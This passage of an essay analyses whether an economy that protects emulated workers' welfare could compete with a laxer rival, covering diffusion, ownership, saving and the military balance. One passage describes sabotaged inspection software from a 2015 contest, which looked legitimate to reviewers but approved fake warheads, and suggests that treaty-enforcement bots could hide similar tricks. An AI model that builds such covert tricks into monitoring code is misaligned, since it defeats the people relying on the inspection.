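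### Copying the other side's techniques

Davidson regards technological diffusion as the most serious objection to the argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting techniques that others had developed. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. To prevent the copying of its technology, a leading country would have to stop its own firms from making profitable sales abroad.

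AI would also be most valuable in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct German workers in German factories, so the machines they build, and the machines those build in turn, would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop AI from spreading. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, but its government also wants to sell AI abroad. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made industrial countries grow faster than the rest, and lists technology exports among the means to American dominance.

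The spread of technology would help whichever economy was behind, which could well be the lax one. A small jurisdiction that started late might double every month only because it could copy the scanning methods, chips and robots that a protecting economy had developed. That spread would also remove much of the advantage of size. If every discovery spread immediately, both economies' growth would depend on the whole world's knowledge instead of their own. A protecting economy that reinvested 90 per cent as much as its rival would then always grow 90 per cent as fast. If growth accelerated, the lax economy would need as many doublings to catch up as it does at steady rates, but it would complete them sooner.

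The ceiling condition would still hold in this case, because it depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. So with full diffusion, a protecting economy with a thousandfold head start and a welfare share of 10 per cent would still reach the limit of the sun's output first, though it would spend much less time ahead on the way there.

A protecting economy can also learn from a harsher one through diffusion. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2012), in *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, model a world in which every country can build on the most advanced country's technology. One country adopts "cutthroat" capitalism, with large rewards for successful entrepreneurs and little help for those who fail, and it makes most of the discoveries. The others choose "cuddly" capitalism, with more social insurance. They remain poorer than the leader but grow at the same rate in the long run,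 and their people may be better off. The recent histories of the United States and Sweden resemble this pattern. Income per head in 2008 was about $43,000 in the United States and $34,300 in Sweden, but the two grew at almost the same rate between 1980 and 2009, 1.59 and 1.56 per cent a year.

In this model, diffusion lets a less inventive economy eventually grow as fast as the leader, though at a lower level of income. This suggests that a protecting economy need not fall ever further behind a more inventive, lax rival, because it could adopt the transferable training methods that the rival discovered. If the leader became cuddly too, leaving no cutthroat country, growth would slow across the world, but this would matter less to protecting economies if they had no lax rival left.

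The model does not help with the welfare share itself, because long-run growth in the model comes from new ideas, while much of the growth in an emulation boom would come from building more factories, computers and workers of existing kinds. Copying a design does not provide the money to build it, and the catch-up formula already assumes equal techniques.

How much diffusion helps also depends on how long it takes. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, shows that a fixed delay in adopting new technology does more damage when the leader's growth is accelerating. The post compares this to a bicycle race, where riders a few seconds apart get further apart in distance as they speed up downhill. Its central scenario assumes that poor countries will put AI to productive use ten years after rich ones.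 After 25 years, the poor countries have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay.

In Davidson's example, two economies follow the same accelerating growth path. If one is 50 per cent larger when both grow by 3 per cent a year, it is about 14 years ahead. It keeps that lead, so if output later doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times larger. At recent growth rates, a country takes roughly 30 years to double its output, which is presumably why Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026) equates having twice a rival's output with a possible 30-year lead in technology.

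When output doubles every month, an economy one year behind the leader is 12 doublings behind, or about 4,100 times smaller. But delays would probably shorten too. In the model behind *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a country adopts machines once they become cheaper than its workers. If machines are ten times less attractive there than in the leading country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years. If their cost halved every month, the delay would be just over three months, and a leader doubling its output monthly would end up only about ten times larger than the follower.

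Whether Davidson's objection still holds during a boom depends partly on how quickly rivals can imitate inventions. Human engineers who needed a year to take apart and imitate a rival's machine would always be far out of date, but in a race between emulation economies, emulations would do this work, and they could run as fast as the emulations that made the invention. An economy would still need time to obtain the machine, test its own version and build a factory to produce it. Diffusion therefore seems likely to keep either side from falling far behind the other's techniques, unless one side works hard to prevent it or has much faster emulations.

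### Can a temporary lead become permanent?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research institute RAND, develops Davidson's argument into a model in which diffusion and self-reinforcing growth compete. A leading bloc gets a temporary advantage in AI for between three months and two years. The model then follows the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Imitation tends to close each gap. But better AI encourages wider use, and wider use gives the developers experience that improves the AI. When hardware is plentiful and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, the gap widens if

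βρ > λ_x λ_z

β measures how strongly use improves quality, and ρ measures how strongly quality increases use. The λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close if neither affected the other. For example, if each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year on its own, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the lead sustains itself if β and ρ are both above 0.2. A permanent lead therefore does not require blocking diffusion completely.

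Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. A longer head start hardly affected how often the gap closed, but it made the gap larger when it widened. Where investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent.

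These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they don't estimate how likely each outcome is. Sytsma varied the effect of the quality gap on its own growth evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that AI accelerated its own improvement in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. When the gap widened without reaching a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. Both blocs save at the same rate, so the model does not test whether a leader could afford a welfare share. It gives some support to the idea that a protecting economy could turn an early lead into a lasting one, but mainly if emulations greatly accelerate research on emulation and the results stay within that economy.

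Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One package of measures, which included restricting the leader's access to advanced hardware and slowing its learning from AI use, prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of the runs with it. In general, acting early worked better than acting forcefully later, which strengthens the case for intervening while a lax neighbour is still small.

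### Dividing the solar system

Davidson also argues that, even if larger economies do not grow faster, a temporary lead on Earth might be enough for a country to take control of the solar energy that misses the planet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so that country would have vastly more than all others combined. It is unclear, though, whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries foresaw the consequences and tried to stop it.

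Even if space resources were divided in proportion to output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Without those resources, a leader with better technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and the others would catch up. If it had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system while it still produced 90 per cent of output, it would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. Arriving first may also bring other advantages. A 2026 Forethought podcast mentions scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failed attempts, and the use of material already in space instead of material launched from Earth. It also discusses whether a lead in space could compensate for falling behind on the ground.

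The date on which the solar system is divided could matter more to a protecting economy than the size of its original lead. The protecting economy that starts 1,000 times larger than its rival and has a welfare share of one third is still about 11 times larger when all the sunlight reaching the Earth is in use. Dividing the solar system in proportion to size at that point would give it more than 90 per cent. If both economies instead kept growing at their earlier rates and claimed resources only as they used them, the lax economy would overtake it about seven doublings later, and would be more than 250 times larger by the time it was using the whole output of the sun.

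The protecting economy should therefore want a treaty on space resources as early as possible. The lax economy would want to wait, because the share it could demand would grow with each month of delay.

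## Could the faster economy buy out the slower one, or could saving keep them level?

A lax economy that had overtaken the protecting one could easily afford to buy it. If it were ten times larger and doubled every month, it would grow by the protecting economy's entire value in about four days, and in eight days it would grow enough to pay twice the market price. But every purchase requires a willing seller and a law that allows the sale. Residents of the protecting economy could also buy assets in the lax one, and at first they would be richer.

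### How a buyout would work

Firms from the unrestricted economy could outbid firms in the protecting economy for anything they could ship home. Suppose running costs take 40 per cent of the value of what a computer's emulations produce, and the protecting economy's rules cost another 20 per cent. A local owner would keep 40 per cent and an owner in the unrestricted economy would keep 60, so the foreign buyer could pay up to 50 per cent more for the computer. Residents of the protecting economy who sold chips, metals or fuel would do well, but factories there would cost more to build.

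Land is different because a buyer cannot move it to a place with other laws. A company from the lax economy that bought a desert in the protecting one would have to obey the local rules on emulations, so it could not use the land more profitably than a local firm. It might still buy the desert for its future value. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth after machines can do all work, Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but will presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

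Suppose a plot of land will earn nothing until the world fills up, after 13 months of monthly doubling. Investors who can double their money every month will pay today only about one eight-thousandth of what the plot will eventually be worth. A seller who reinvests the price and all the returns can buy the plot back at the end. A seller who spends a tenth of the returns can buy back only about 41 per cent of it. On these assumptions, selling the land at a fair price harms the seller only if they spend some of the proceeds.

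Foreigners can buy a large part of a country's resources without conquering it. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's figure that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Forethought asks whether American AI companies could gradually buy most of the world's physical capital, but leaves the question open. This might happen partly because one owner who refuses to sell does little to protect the country's independence, so citizens acting separately may sell more than they would choose to sell together.

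### What a ban on foreign ownership would cost

A government could forbid these sales, as many governments already do for some farmland and defence companies. Local owners would then get lower prices, because the richest bidders could not take part. The country would also lose some foreign investment, though perhaps not much, since investors from lax economies could earn more at home. Losing the techniques that foreign firms bring might matter more. If output doubled every month and the ban put the whole economy a month behind, the economy would be half the size it could have been. It would still grow at the same rate, so the proportional gap would not widen unless the delay grew.

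The government could also let foreigners buy land and tax the rent. Trammell and Patel point out that a land tax does not reduce the amount of land, and that landlords cannot move land abroad. The tax cannot raise more than the land earns, which is about 5 per cent of income at present. If running costs take 40 per cent of output, that revenue would pay emulations about an eighth above subsistence. The tax would raise far more once land became scarce, so a government that kept the power to tax land could afford better protections after the boom than during it. Foreign owners would have a strong incentive to lobby against the tax and plenty of money to do so.

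### Capital and taxpayers that leave

A ban on foreign buyers does not stop residents from investing abroad. If employers pay for the protections, a factory earns less in the protecting economy than in the lax one, so its owner will want to build the next factory abroad.

Trammell and Patel show how fast this could happen with the example of an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its taxes. The investor can put all new investment in the other country without moving any existing machines. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. If capital doubled every month, it would take about 18 days.

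Even a small difference in returns could have this effect. Under the simple rule from earlier, a welfare share of 1 per cent lengthens the doubling time by only 1 per cent. But if owners cared only about returns and could invest anywhere, they would make all their new investments abroad because of that 1 per cent, and the home economy would stop growing. Residents would still get richer, but their gains would come from factories governed by another country's laws.

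Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile. Computer processors lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, compared with a rule of thumb of 5 to 10 per cent for equipment, so owners have to replace them often and can choose a new location each time. Investors would no longer need a skilled local population, and they might put factories at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

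A government can reduce the incentive to leave by taxing what residents spend instead of what their factories earn. A flat tax on consumption does not discourage saving, because it falls equally on spending now and spending later. The revenue could pay for emulations' welfare, as long as the government also controlled copying. Rich residents could still emigrate, though Trammell and Patel observe that people care more about where they live than about where their capital is. If protections cost 10 per cent of residents' total income and the people who earned half of that income emigrated, the cost to those who stayed would rise to 20 per cent of their income, which would persuade more of them to go.

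Other countries could pressure a lax jurisdiction that attracted this money. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States if they failed to report American account holders, and Switzerland abandoned its banking secrecy. Such threats work because tax havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon be able to threaten anyone who tried to punish it.

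### Buying shares in the lax economy

Money going abroad is less of a problem if the residents who send it keep the returns. In 1994, Hanson advised humans who expected to lose their jobs to emulations to diversify their wealth, and to include shares in firms that lend emulations the money to buy their hardware. If emulations spent enough of their wages on repaying these loans, most humans would gain more as investors than they lost as workers. For this to work, lenders would need some legal freedom, such as the right to refuse credit to a copy whose relatives had deliberately defaulted. Hanson also wanted people to be able to exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He was writing about humans and emulations who share an economy, but a country could follow the same advice.

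A protecting economy with a large head start could buy most of the lax economy with a very small part of its capital. If it is 1,000 times larger than its rival, 1 per cent of its capital is worth ten times as much as everything in the lax economy. If its residents invested that 1 per cent there on the first day, they would own about 91 per cent of the lax economy. They could keep that share as long as they reinvested all the returns, however fast the lax economy grew.

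Investment from the protecting economy would also speed up the lax economy's growth. If the lax economy doubled every month and the protecting economy every two months, the lax economy would overtake the protecting economy's domestic output in about 13 months instead of 20. But residents of the protecting economy would then own most of the lax economy's factories. An early lead in size can therefore become a lasting share of ownership, even if the lead disappears.

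In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Patel discussed a similar plan with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, for countries like India and Nigeria if they have no part in producing AI. They favoured buying shares in the world economy, perhaps through a state fund. Patel worried that the fastest-growing companies might be private and closed to ordinary investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent recently, according to Trammell and Patel's essay. Trammell thought buying a broad range of shares was still fairly easy and would probably become easier. It might be harder to buy into a lax economy whose best firms belonged to a few families of copies, since those firms could soon finance themselves.

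The plan also depends on the lax government respecting foreign property. If its own citizens owned only 9 per cent of the country's capital, they would have a motive to tax or confiscate the rest. The protecting government could threaten to seize lax-owned land in return, but the threat would deter confiscation only while the two sets of holdings were worth about the same.

There is also a moral problem, because the residents would be living on income from practices that they forbid at home. In an economy where capital can build workers, their investment would pay for more emulations living at subsistence, so they would be taking part in those practices. As majority owners, they could make their firms follow the protecting economy's rules, but the remaining 9 per cent of the lax economy would then outgrow those firms. They might also get used to the income, and voters whose pensions came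 from lax firms would have a reason to oppose sanctions against them. Hanson would presumably object less, provided that the emulations had agreed to be copied.

### Why the most patient savers end up with the capital

To keep their share of the lax economy, residents must reinvest what they earn. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) considered who would save and who would not, imagining families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. A family with a discount rate of 2 per cent gives a pleasure about 2 per cent less weight for each year it has to wait. Families save if the return on capital is above their discount rate; otherwise, they spend their wealth and run up debts. Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the point at which more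 income can no longer make a family better off.

*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) makes a version of this conjecture precise for households that cannot borrow. In the model's steady state, the most patient households own all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Unrestricted copying would push those wages down to subsistence for an emulation.

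Capital has not already gone to the best savers because, as Trammell and Patel explain, its return falls and wages rise as the rich accumulate more of it. This depends on a shortage of workers, which copying would end. The world's wealth would then go to people who started out rich, saved the most, bound themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and took the right amount of risk. If an investment has an even chance each month of tripling or becoming worthless, anyone who puts in everything each time will soon be ruined, but someone who puts in a quarter of their wealth will grow about 6 per cent richer a month in the long run.

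Albrecht (2026) notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this argument involves many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays taxes. In the interview, Imas objected that rich people usually tire of accumulating money and buy things or build libraries. Trammell replied that some never do, and that in the past their heirs and foundations spent the money for them. An emulation need not die, and it could leave its fortune to a copy with the same habits.

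Patience might matter less in a boom than these results suggest. In one special case that Ramsey works out, a family living on its capital saves the fraction

s = (r − ρ) / (αr)

of its income. Here r is the return on capital, ρ is the family's discount rate, and α measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to the family. If α is 2 and capital earns 5 per cent a year, a family with a discount rate of 1 per cent saves 40 per cent of its income, and one with a rate of 4 per cent saves only 10. If reinvested capital doubled every month, both would save almost exactly half. But a family whose α was 1.5 would save two thirds, and one whose α was 3 would save one third. In a boom, the winners would be people who never get tired of having more. Patience would matter again when growth slowed.

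In all these models, treating workers badly helps an owner only if it leaves more to reinvest. Suppose owners in an economy without protections spend 30 per cent of output on themselves and reinvest the other 70 per cent. A protecting economy that spends 10 per cent on its emulations and 15 per cent on its owners reinvests 75 per cent, so it grows faster.

This advantage probably would not last, because the lax economy would have thrifty owners too. Suppose half of its capital belongs to people who spend nothing and half to people who spend 60 per cent of their returns, so that average spending is 30 per cent of returns. If fully reinvested capital doubles every month, the thrifty owners will have 92 per cent of the capital after six months, and average spending will be below 5 per cent. Thrifty owners would also come to hold a larger share of capital in the protecting economy, but its total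 spending could never fall below the welfare share. Saving at home can therefore keep the economies level only for a time. To keep up indefinitely, the protecting economy's residents would need to own shares in the lax one.

The two sides might instead agree to save less. Trammell and Patel mention a minimum rate of spending to stop those who save most from outgrowing everyone else. If a treaty made both economies spend 20 per cent of output, the protecting economy could spend it on emulations and the lax one on palaces, and neither would grow relative to the other. Without such a treaty, each might cut its spending to keep up with the other, and both could end up with the same relative wealth but less to enjoy.

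### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Shulman argued that a civilisation devoted to good lives could compete with one devoted only to growth, because saving only postpones spending. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising an empty universe at the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians would fall behind if they started building good lives at every star they reached. But they can expand at nearly full speed until they have claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start using what they own.

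The plan would barely slow the Eudaimonians. Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, each carrying an AI, star maps and a vast technical library. An instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to this data, and the data would be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guesses the Eudaimonians might be slower by one part in a trillion. They would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts over ten billion light years, far less than the differences chance would cause.

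Because space is expanding, probes can only ever reach galaxies within a few billion light years, so the race ends before this handicap matters. If resources were endless, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. The Eudaimonians' goals would also be unlikely to change on the way, since computers can compare redundant copies of an instruction and correct errors. At first they would have to waste some resources, for instance by taking whole solar systems apart to launch slightly faster probes, but they could stop as the reachable universe filled up and there was less to gain. They might end up with about half of everything, which Shulman considers half as good as having it all.

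*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes a harsher version of the race. In Hanson's model, colonists spread between oases, which are stars or other concentrations of resources. Everyone has the same technology, which has stopped improving. At each oasis, colonists build up equipment until local growth slows, then launch seeds towards new oases. A colony's value is the expected value of the colonies its seeds will found, and comfort adds nothing to it. After many generations, only the fastest strategies remain at the front. These colonists spend very little on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after they leave. If everyone kept racing, the region behind them would be left with wrecked seeds, abandoned colonies and few good resources.

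However, Hanson's model also leaves room for the Eudaimonians. He assumes that defending a settled oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it. Colonists at the front can therefore leave behind a few settlers to hold the oasis indefinitely, without slowing down much themselves. Selection works against this behaviour "only weakly", so the frontier could be harsh while people in the much larger region behind it lived as they pleased. Replying to Shulman, Hanson agreed that patient competitors could keep a large share of the resources, but said that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human. Hanson estimates that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his whole set of assumptions fits at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

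Shulman's argument relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people with good values can copy any strategy that works for their competitors and then use the winnings differently. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) says this may well be false. "Locusts", competitors whose goal is to burn resources, might gain an edge by burning what everyone else wants to keep, and no treaty could stop them because they want nothing that a treaty could offer in exchange. Most owners in a lax economy would be easier to bargain with, since they presumably want to enjoy their wealth at some point. In another of Carlsmith's examples, which is closer to the case of emulations, the winning strategy might itself involve suffering or exploitation, so copying it would defeat the purpose of winning.

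### What an emulation economy can postpone

When a reader asked Shulman whether the probes themselves might suffer, he replied that they would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. In an emulation economy, by contrast, minds do the work of expansion, and each doubling adds more of them.

Even so, a protecting economy could postpone part of what it gives its emulations. Paying them twice subsistence triples the doubling time in the earlier example, from one month to three. If the economy paid three quarters of the extra pay in shares that the emulations could not sell until the boom ended, its welfare share would fall from 40 per cent to 10, and it would double every 1.2 months. It could also store emulations that had finished their work and restart them when computers were plentiful. But the wait might be very long for those still working, since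 an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience a 13-month boom as more than a century.

Decent treatment at work cannot be deferred, because rest, the right to refuse a task and protection from torture are useless to an emulation who gets them after the work is over. Deferred pay also does nothing for a copy who works for an hour and never runs again. Most of the good lives the economy created later would belong to others.

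Someone who cares only about total welfare might accept that. When a workforce doubles every month, all the work done since the boom began equals about six weeks' work by the final workforce. If the final population then lived well for centuries, its happiness could easily outweigh the misery of the boom. People who think each worker has a claim not to be sacrificed for others would reject this reasoning, and protections such as a right to refuse work usually rest on their view.

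The same arithmetic suggests a compromise, because about seven eighths of a boom's work happens in its last three doublings. A government could let the boom begin without protections and introduce them, at a welfare share of one third, for the last three doublings before the resource ceiling. Its rival would then gain about 1.5 doublings on it, compared with 6.5 if the protections had applied through all 13 doublings. Workers early in the boom would be unprotected, but most of the workers who ever lived during it would have protection.

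The government would find it hard to keep its promise after doing the opposite for ten doublings of the economy. By then, the richest owners would be those who had reinvested most, and investors would have spent the whole boom copying workers who accepted its conditions. Carlsmith warns that competition favours people who come to value growth for its own sake. A country that meant to behave like Locusts for only a year might have few Eudaimonians left in charge by the end.

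## Could the faster economy overpower the slower one?

A protecting economy that refused to sell its land could still lose it by force. Shulman expected that a large enough lead would let one power disarm the rest. He added that some emulations would accept losses in war that no human population would. Hanson thought that the arrival of emulations did not determine whether attack or defence would have the advantage, or how fast a country could arm compared with how fast its economy grew. How long a slower economy could hold out depends heavily on both.

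### A war that kills 90 per cent of the winners

Shulman imagines two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. If the attackers care about their own survival, this is a disaster, because each faces a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism, whose members accept deletion for the good of the family, would treat the same losses as ordinary turnover. It could replace the dead as soon as it had built new hardware with the spoils of war.

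If the retaliation also destroyed 90 per cent of the hardware, an economy that doubles every month would take about 3.3 months to recover. But a third country that stayed out of the war would grow tenfold in the meantime, so if it had been the same size as the winner before the war, it would end up ten times larger. So a war like this makes sense mainly when there are only two serious powers, or when the winner captures enough to make up for what it lost. A strike that destroyed the other side completely would leave only land, minerals and sunlight to capture.

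Bostrom and Shulman later described a more profitable attack, in which the attacker hacks into a country's computers and replaces the emulations running on them. Killing a human population destroys what its country produces, but this attack keeps the hardware running and lets the attacker take the output. Even so, capturing an intact economy of equal size would only double the attacker's own, and a lax economy could achieve the same doubling by growing for another month. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that rivals may be more likely to race for overwhelming dominance than to attack at once and risk heavy losses. A rival that gained such dominance could coerce the others easily, and an ultimatum may be enough.

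The war example also exaggerates the difference between superorganisms and other emulations. Hanson points out that emulated soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, because they risk only their bodies and hardware. Citizens of a protecting economy could keep backups too, and those whose backups survived a war would lose only their most recent memories. Superorganisms also might not govern a lax economy. Its rulers would have the usual reasons for caution if they cared about their own survival and retaliation could reach both them and their backups, even if their workers cared little about dying.

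### How output becomes military strength

A fast-growing economy invests so much that it could arm quickly. If an economy that doubles every month diverted all its investment to weapons, after one month the weapons would be worth about 70 per cent of its capital. A country that invests a fifth of its output, and whose capital is worth three years of output, would need about ten years to reach the same share. This assumes that factories can switch to weapons immediately. Even if they needed several weeks, a neighbour would get little warning, so it would have to keep large forces ready or inspect the factories constantly.

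However, total output can be a poor guide to strength. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that population and GDP are misleading measures of power because they are gross figures. Beckley would subtract a country's liabilities from its assets, which reveals the weaknesses of countries such as China. Even a very large country has little left for an army if its people consume almost everything they produce.

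A lax economy has a huge population living at subsistence. This might favour the protecting economy, but only if running costs take most of the lax economy's output and so leave it a small surplus. The table uses the earlier assumption that running costs take 40 per cent of output, and adds a lax economy that is twice as large but so crowded that running costs take 90 per cent.

| | Output | Running costs | Welfare spending | Left for growth or war |
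|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax economy | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Protecting economy | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Crowded lax economy | 200 | 180 | 0 | 20 |

The crowded economy has twice the output of the protecting one but half the surplus. An economy might become this crowded if enthusiasts copied themselves until upkeep took nearly all their income. Owners who copy for profit would stop much earlier, and in their economy low wages increase the surplus. The protecting economy could suspend its welfare spending during a war, which would give it 60 to spend, the same as its lax rival. So the distinction between gross and net power matters a great deal when comparing human societies, but it probably would not keep a well-run lax economy from overpowering a protecting one.

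### What could stop the stronger side

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle keep competition from deciding how everyone lives. A world government could ban practices that bring an economic or military advantage. Many states could coordinate closely enough to agree not to use them. A strong enough defensive advantage could let each country ignore what the others did.

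Assadi finds it hard to see how competition could fail to shape the future if there were no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage. Anyone who agrees can use estimates for each condition to calculate a minimum probability that competition will shape the future. Suppose you give a world government a 30 per cent chance, strong coordination a 30 per cent chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 40 per cent chance if there is neither. The chance that none of them exists is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent. These estimates are only illustrative, since Assadi gives none. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how confident someone would have to be that at least one condition will hold before dismissing the danger.

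A world government could begin without conquest. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot use force, but it helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons. A protecting bloc could likewise offer chips or scanning equipment only to countries that limited copying. This incentive would stop working once a lax economy could make these things itself.

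Coordination has worked without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. States have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Limits on copying would be harder to maintain than either of these agreements, because an economy that cheated for a month could double in size.

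Inspection is the hardest part of a treaty on copying, since a country could hide emulations on almost any computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", artificial agents that two rivals build to enforce an agreement. Assadi warns that one side might sabotage the shared design, and cites a 2015 programming contest run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on disarmament. Contestants had to write warhead-inspection software that looked legitimate to expert readers but would approve fakes. The winning program altered how much data it analysed during a real inspection, so that an object containing very little nuclear material passed as a weapon. Software for finding hidden emulations could contain similar tricks.

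Assadi's historical example of defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Before ocean navigation improved, farmers could not reach the most remote islands, so the foragers there kept their way of life. In a boom that compressed centuries of invention into a few years, a barrier like distance might not last long. Assadi also mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry groups of galaxies too far apart to attack one another, but this will take tens of billions of years, too late to protect a country in a race on Earth.

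### How much time a defensive advantage buys

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Call this ratio D. If D is 10, an attacker needs ten times the defender's forces, and if both sides spend the same share of output on arms, it needs an economy ten times larger. The lax economy must therefore complete log₂(D) more doublings than its rival after it has caught up. The extra time this takes is

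delay = log₂(D) / (1/d_L − 1/d_P)

This has the same form as the catch-up formula, so a tenfold defensive advantage gives the slower economy exactly as much time as a tenfold head start. The table is for a lax economy that doubles every month.

| Protecting economy doubles every | Delay, D = 3 | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 months | 17 months | 37 months | 73 months | 110 months |
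| 1.5 months | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 6.6 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Even an extraordinary defence that made conquest a thousand times as expensive would delay defeat by less than two years in the last row. Any fixed ratio only delays defeat, because exponential growth overcomes it in a fixed time.

The burden of defence also rises as the gap widens. Suppose D is 10 and the lax economy spends a fifth of its output on weapons. If the two economies are the same size, the protecting economy needs to spend only 2 per cent of its output to defend itself. If its rival is ten times larger, it needs to spend 20 per cent, and if its rival is 50 times larger, it needs to spend everything it produces. It would have to choose between its army and its welfare spending long before that point. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models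 two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is much easier than attack, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes large forces and any war is also large.

A defensive advantage protects the lax economy too. Suppose that the protecting economy starts 1,000 times larger and doubles every two months, the lax economy doubles every month, and D is 10. The protecting economy could invade during the first 13 months or so, while it is still more than ten times larger. For about 13 months after that, neither side could conquer the other, and from about month 27 the lax economy could conquer its rival. If D were 100, the protecting economy would have less than seven months in which to act. A government that hoped to stop a lax neighbour by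 force would want attack to be easy at first and hard later, but that combination is unlikely.

The delay can keep the protecting economy safe if growth ends before its rival is able to overpower it. With a thousandfold head start, the protecting economy could have a welfare share of up to 43 per cent without being overtaken in a race for the Earth's sunlight, or up to 18 per cent in a race for the sun's whole output. If the rival must be ten times larger to conquer it, these limits rise to about 58 and 25 per cent. The protecting economy could then end up smaller than its rival and still be safe, provided the rival did not later find a way to attack with fewer resources.

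### Defences that improve as both sides spend more

So far D has been a constant. A common definition implies that if $3 million of attacking forces can just overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million can just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this ratio often changes with the size of the forces. They find that as both sides invest more, the advantage may shift towards the attacker at first and towards the defender later.

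In their model of an invasion, the front has a limited number of places to attack. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few places. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each place, and breaking through takes a local advantage. Suppose there are ten places, the attacker needs twice as many troops as the defender at any one of them, and each place fits at most one unit of troops. If each side has one unit in total, about 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units break through. With four each, the amount falls back to 0.8, and with five each, nothing gets through.

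The result for five units is especially important for a slower economy. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every place, and the attacker would need more than one unit at a single place to break through. No place has room for that many, so in this model the defence holds against an attacker of any size. The cost of the defence also stays the same as long as the front does not change. If filling the front took 40 per cent of the protecting economy's output at the start of a boom, it would take little more than 1 per cent after that output had doubled five times.

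The same pattern appears in their model of cyberattacks, in which both sides search for flaws in the defender's software. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side finds them at random. If each side finds two, the attacker will have, on average, 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all ten. Emulated programmers would be cheap, so a protecting economy might search its software thoroughly enough to find nearly every flaw. This would be especially useful if the main threat was an attacker who wanted to seize its computers intact.

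These results are encouraging for defenders, but they depend on simple assumptions. The invasion model has only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they have not explored this in depth. An attacker 1,000 times richer could keep sending new forces until the defender ran out of reinforcements. It could also invent a weapon that bypasses the front. Any new software in the protecting economy would also bring new flaws.

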